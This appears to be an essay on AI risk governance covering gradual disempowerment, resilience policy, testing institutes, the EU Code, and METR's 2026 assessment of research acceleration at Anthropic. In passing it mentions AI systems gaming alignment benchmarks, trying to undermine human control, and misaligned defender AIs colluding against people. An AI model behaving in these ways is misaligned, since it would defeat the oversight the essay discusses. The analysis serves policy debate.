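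Whether resistance works probably depends on its timing. A strike is much less powerful once machines can replace the strikers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and better AI to help solve it. Waiting is sensible for detailed remedies, but it assumes that people will notice the problem while they can still do something about it. Governments could start measuring human influence now at little cost, and decide in advance what change would prompt them to act.

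The probability of gradual disempowerment is even less certain than that of most AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch's personal estimate, made in 2024, of an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Neither this figure nor the guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes from a model of the steps that would lead to disempowerment. Because the risk has no good estimate and no proven remedy, the case for funding measurement and research is stronger than the case for burdensome restrictions.

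### Resilience instead of targeting particular scenarios

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it. They reject policy based on estimates of existential risk and instead recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defence against catastrophe. Many resilience measures work whether a human or an AI starts the harm, so governments can adopt them without first agreeing on which scenario is most likely.

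A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), supports the case with the history of computer security. After worms first spread across the internet, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and distributed fixes more quickly. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Tools that found flaws far faster than any person were freely available, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological risks, the paper recommends screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

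Kapoor and Narayanan oppose non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear non-proliferation is at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep dangerous abilities scarce. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat those controls and leave society unprepared for the risks.

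Governments neglect resilience, even though it may offer good value per dollar, because no single official can deliver it. Protecting hospitals, schools and power grids requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an executive order can restrict a few AI companies at once.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly, leaving institutions little time to adapt. It also argues that strengthening defenders does not help if their own AI is misaligned, because the attacker's and defender's AIs might cooperate against both sides. Finally, it doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society more adaptable, and compares the problem to financial sanctions, which are easier to enforce with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

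The objection about misaligned defenders is convincing for loss of control but much weaker for ordinary misuse. For example, a hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack whoever launched it. Resilience also offers limited protection against gradual disempowerment, because the institutions that would normally correct it are themselves losing their connection to human interests.

Resilience does not remove the need to set priorities either. A government with $100 million still has to choose between securing hospital software and screening orders for genetic material, so it needs to estimate how much risk each would remove. It can avoid only the narrower question of whether a terrorist, a criminal or an AI system is most likely to start the emergency.

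Both camps support some of the same measures, including transparency requirements. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour audits and legal protection for safety researchers, while the AI Futures Project lists incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Romanosky and colleagues also recommend structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers. These measures impose little burden compared with a ban, apply to many risks and produce evidence that would improve later decisions, so they are good candidates for early action even while the ranking is disputed. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for researchers. The White House accord has since produced a commitment to outside audits, but it is voluntary.

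## How researchers and governments work together

Disclosure rules and outside audits reduce risk only if the evidence they produce reaches someone who can act on it. The fifth premise of the argument for rankings is that institutions pass technical priorities from the laboratory to the inspector's checklist without distorting them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical side of this work, which it calls technical AI governance and defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Unlike most safety research, technical AI governance doesn't aim to make AI systems themselves safer.

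Reuel and colleagues describe three tasks for technical AI governance. Researchers can identify where governments need to act, for example by following progress in AI video closely enough to predict the risk from deepfakes. They can help governments choose between policies, since technical details may determine whether a registration rule works better than a disclosure rule. They can also improve enforcement. For instance, a reliable way to test a model from the outside would let auditors check many more models than they can now.

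A ranking of failure modes can help governments identify risks and inform policy, but it can't enforce anything. For example, many governments are interested in watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated content that a detector program can pick up. Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current watermarks can do what policymakers want. A government could rank disinformation correctly, choose a sensible rule against it, and still fail because nobody has built a tool good enough to enforce the rule.

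Some of the capacities that governance needs also conflict with each other. Outside researchers need access to models, but the more people have access, the harder it is to keep a model secure. Reuel and colleagues don't try to resolve this conflict, which companies and governments repeatedly face.

### From a finding to a duty

A technical finding usually has to go through many people before it changes what a company must do. The table uses biological risk as its example because researchers and officials have worked on every step.

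| Step | Who usually does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Researchers in companies, universities and non-profits | A model matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems |
| Replication | An independent team | Active Site tests whether novices with models do better in a real laboratory |
| Threat model | Risk modellers and subject experts | Righetti estimates the chance that a very small group starts an epidemic |
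| Evaluation | Company testers, government institutes, outside evaluators | Testers run biology benchmarks on each new model |
| Threshold | Company leaders | Developers decide which results call for extra safeguards |
| Duty | Legislators and the experts who draft codes | The EU Code requires developers to assess the risk |
| Report | The developer | The company sends its assessment to the AI Office |
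| Revision | The developer, evaluator or legislator whose work was wrong | A reviewer finds a flaw and the company corrects its report |

The steps often happen out of order. The final EU Code appeared in July 2025, the same summer that Active Site ran its trial, so the duty existed before anyone knew whether the models helped novices. Acting first was reasonable because a late safeguard may be useless, but it makes revision, the step institutions find easiest to skip, more important.

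In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

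METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it kept its original review online so that readers could see what had been wrong. An official who saw only the conclusion would have learned nothing from the review, since the conclusion didn't change. METR had also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before it fully automated it. Six months later, this kind of speedup was the main question about Anthropic's models.

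### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and studies safeguards. It has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers to cooperate. A company may show more to a partner than to an inspector, but it can also stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The fix was unusually quick and needed no legislation or ranking, because the flaws were specific and OpenAI was able and motivated to repair them. A finding that a whole class of models should stay unreleased would meet much more resistance. The US executive order on early government access to advanced models is also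 voluntary, so a developer could withhold the model that most needs testing.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and EU law restricts what it may do with confidential ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code also gives the Office forecasts that outsiders rarely see. For each risk with defined tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If developers estimate honestly, the Office can prepare for a risk before a model creates it.

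The Office's Scientific Panel is the most direct way for a researcher's finding to lead to a legal duty, because an alert from its experts can lead the Commission to designate a model. The panel can't demand evidence from a company, so it has to persuade the Commission to ask for it. Its alerts also concern particular models, which makes them more useful for adding a dangerous model to the list than for deciding which kind of risk deserves the most staff.

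### Drafting groups, reviews and standards

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter came from industry, universities and policymaking, and had nine months to finish it. They could put technical findings into a legal document almost directly. But a drafting group usually disbands when the text is finished, while the research continues. The chairs therefore asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, which is a short interval for a legal text but a very long one for AI. They also asked for emergency updates in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office between reviews.

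The International AI Safety Report 2026 has the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It gives officials a common account of the evidence, which is useful when a company and a campaign group contradict each other.

The International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but doesn't rank them or recommend policies. It probably couldn't have won wide support otherwise, because governments that accept the same facts may want very different laws. Officials therefore have to find their priorities elsewhere. The 2026 edition came out in February, so it doesn't cover that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Bengio's team had already begun publishing shorter updates because a yearly report was too slow.

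Standards bodies move even more slowly. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards that were to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Companies build their procedures around standards, so a standard can have a lasting effect whether it is good or bad. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

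This is a strong argument against a standard that certifies a model as safe from loss of control, but a weaker one against standards for the assessment process. Officials could specify which records an evaluator may inspect, how the evaluator is paid, and what a company must disclose about redactions without knowing how to measure a model's intentions.

### Incident reports and people who change jobs

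Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, but their quality depends on the records behind them. The EU Code's preamble notes that information about an incident is often scattered and may be partly lost by the time a company realises what happened. Signatories therefore have to track relevant information in advance. The preamble also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

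A report also has to reach the right person. OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare break-in to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Governments have the same problem when contacting each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a US decision to set up an incident hotline with China. The Code's chairs recommended a dedicated channel for employees to contact the AI Office anonymously about cases their company doesn't report.

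People who change jobs bring unwritten knowledge with them, such as which benchmarks a company's own staff distrust. The chairs present the UK institute as a model. Its team of headhunters approaches candidates in person, including in California, and it hires technical staff quickly and pays them far more than government usually does. It has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

An expert from one of these companies may understand its tests better than any civil servant, but may also share its view of which risks matter. A testing team made up entirely of former cybersecurity staff would probably find mostly cybersecurity problems. Recruiting from several companies helps, but less so if they all work on the same few risks. A government that wants to set its priorities independently of the industry also needs people who have studied labour markets, elections or public health.

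### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can see more of developers' work than most officials can. According to its website, METR has worked with several large developers, partners with the UK institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives the EU AI Office technical help. Its 2025 progress report describes plans for research on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring to directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk.

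METR's access to Anthropic changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a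 redaction is justified.

Anthropic compares having METR's researchers inside the company to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for the regulator, has legal powers and can pass confidential evidence to colleagues with the authority to act on it, whereas METR's researchers are there at Anthropic's invitation and nobody has to act on what they find.

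### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

One METR assessment drew on a company's internal data and later reached a parliamentary committee. It was about automated AI research, which could shorten the time available for testing each new model and might eventually leave people unable to keep up.

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for this risk, and Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at baseline. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

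METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models. These scores matter because a model may already be speeding up research inside the company while outsiders are still studying its predecessor. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

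Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

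These numbers can't establish which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches the upper half of the interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. The answer also depends on whether the baseline is Anthropic's past pace or the pace it would have today without AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would today without AI.

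In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and it may still fail.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it did next

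METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could accelerate other developers. It could redact anything that was not already public, which was broader than the terms it had announced in October. METR could still say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

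Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compares three versions of its filings for investors. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of an important safety decision through a filing meant to protect them financially, while people who followed only the company's safety pages could easily have missed it.

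The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in a safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that the model had probably not met the threshold. This doesn't contradict the filing, which was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

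The evidence doesn't establish that METR's assessment led Anthropic to admit it had crossed a threshold and then to slow down, although the order of events suggests it. Amodei's explanation of the delay mentions neither METR's estimate nor the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision about the threshold on forecasts, whereas METR's headline estimate measured past progress. Anthropic also had the underlying data before METR did, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The same internal data could have led the company to invite METR in, revise its filings and delay the training run, even if METR's report influenced none of these decisions.

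The delay fits Anthropic's plan for the threshold, which includes work on security and alignment. The plan also calls for recording critical AI development and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. To find out whether METR's work influenced the delay, someone would need to know when Anthropic decided on it and what evidence its leaders had at the time. An evaluator inside the company could ask for those records.

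Even if METR's work contributed, the effect on risk may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

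### Where the evidence dropped out

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The table compares the information each group had.

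| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | The internal data | Agreement on how much of the acceleration came from AI |
| METR's team | Scores for unreleased models, training data, forecasts, interviews | Direct use of the unreleased models, and anything Anthropic declined to share |
| Readers of METR's report | The conclusions and the benchmark analysis | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
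| Investors | A statement that Anthropic had met the threshold | The size and timing of the acceleration it expected |
| The Commons committee | The public report and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions | Any means of checking the hidden evidence |

Anthropic's public risk report in August left out some information from the private version before METR published anything. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two and adding that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" is correct for that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section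 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Experts outside the assessment also disagreed about what the public version meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra, who read the report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not describing the assessment team's verdict. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The committee therefore knows the estimated pace but can't check how long it is likely to last. The redaction is a serious omission for anyone setting priorities, because a pace that has doubled and will soon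 level off is a reason to watch the company closely, whereas one that will keep doubling could be a reason to move loss of control to the top of the list.

There is a good reason for the redactions. If Anthropic described exactly how it had doubled its pace, its competitors could do the same, which would add to the danger the warning was about. But that reason doesn't obviously justify keeping the details from every public body. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't suggest letting the institute check the redacted evidence on the committee's behalf. Such a check would be a sensible compromise, since the institute already works with the company on the security of its models. The committee would not learn how the research works, but it would have a second opinion independent of METR's judgement.

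Mowshowitz supports a call for the US Congress to subpoena the evidence. A subpoena would be most useful if staff with technical training could read the material in confidence. Otherwise legislators might receive thousands of pages of training metrics and still have to ask Anthropic what they mean. Amodei's essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. A law on embedded evaluators could also specify which officials may see material withheld from the public, so that companies would no longer decide this case by case.

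The fifth premise therefore fails because institutions passed on a warning about one risk but left out much of the evidence about its size, so officials can't compare it with the others. The institutions didn't reverse the order of the risks or confuse one with another. The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code similarly list risks without ranking them. Most of the ranking still happens when a company decides what to test or an agency decides whom to hire.

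### Money, time and staff

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free use of the company's models, mainly for analysing data. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

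Depending on a client's fees can influence even an honest evaluator. When an estimate is this uncertain, several methods are defensible, and some give answers above the threshold while others give answers below it. A firm that hopes to renew its contract may choose a method that suits the client without realizing it. Paying evaluators from a shared fund would reduce this pressure, particularly if a public body chose the evaluator. Free access to models is a smaller problem than a fee, but an evaluator whose research depends on that access still has a reason to keep the developer happy.

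Relying on a few trusted evaluators creates another weakness. If METR advises the AI Office, partners with the UK institute and assesses the companies, a mistake in its methods could affect all of them. This would be a common-cause failure, as when a monitor is trained on the same flawed data as the model it checks. Officials who hear the same conclusion from three organisations should ask whether their analyses were independent.

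Evaluators who hold companies' secrets are also targets for theft. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the network METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security. Wider access will require more such spending, which a consulting firm can afford more easily than a small non-profit.

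Reviews also take time. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models about 16 weeks later. If the company was progressing twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in 32. By the time an outsider confirms that a model was safe, the company may be using a considerably stronger one.

The EU has too few AI safety staff. The Code's chairs called for a safety unit of 100 people at the AI Office, within a team of 200 for the whole AI Act. The unit originally had about 40 people, and the Office was adding 38 when enforcement began. Even if all 38 joined the unit, it would have about 80.

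The METR assessment gives a rough idea of how many staff close supervision would need. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. The AI Office would need 60 such assessments a year, or about 1,650 person-weeks, to cover all four of the Code's specified risks at each of 15 developers. At 46 working weeks a year, that is 36 full-time staff, nearly the whole of the original unit, which would leave almost nobody to handle incidents, read companies' reports or answer the Scientific Panel. With only five developers, 12 people would be enough. A unit of 100 therefore looks reasonable, but the Office would have to choose its cases carefully until it had that many staff.

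The chairs also worried about how the existing staff spend their time. They found the staff exceptional but constantly occupied with urgent deadlines, so nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for enforcement. They asked for a separate foresight unit of people with strong technical records. Without one, the Office could carry out its current priorities well but be late to notice that those priorities had changed.
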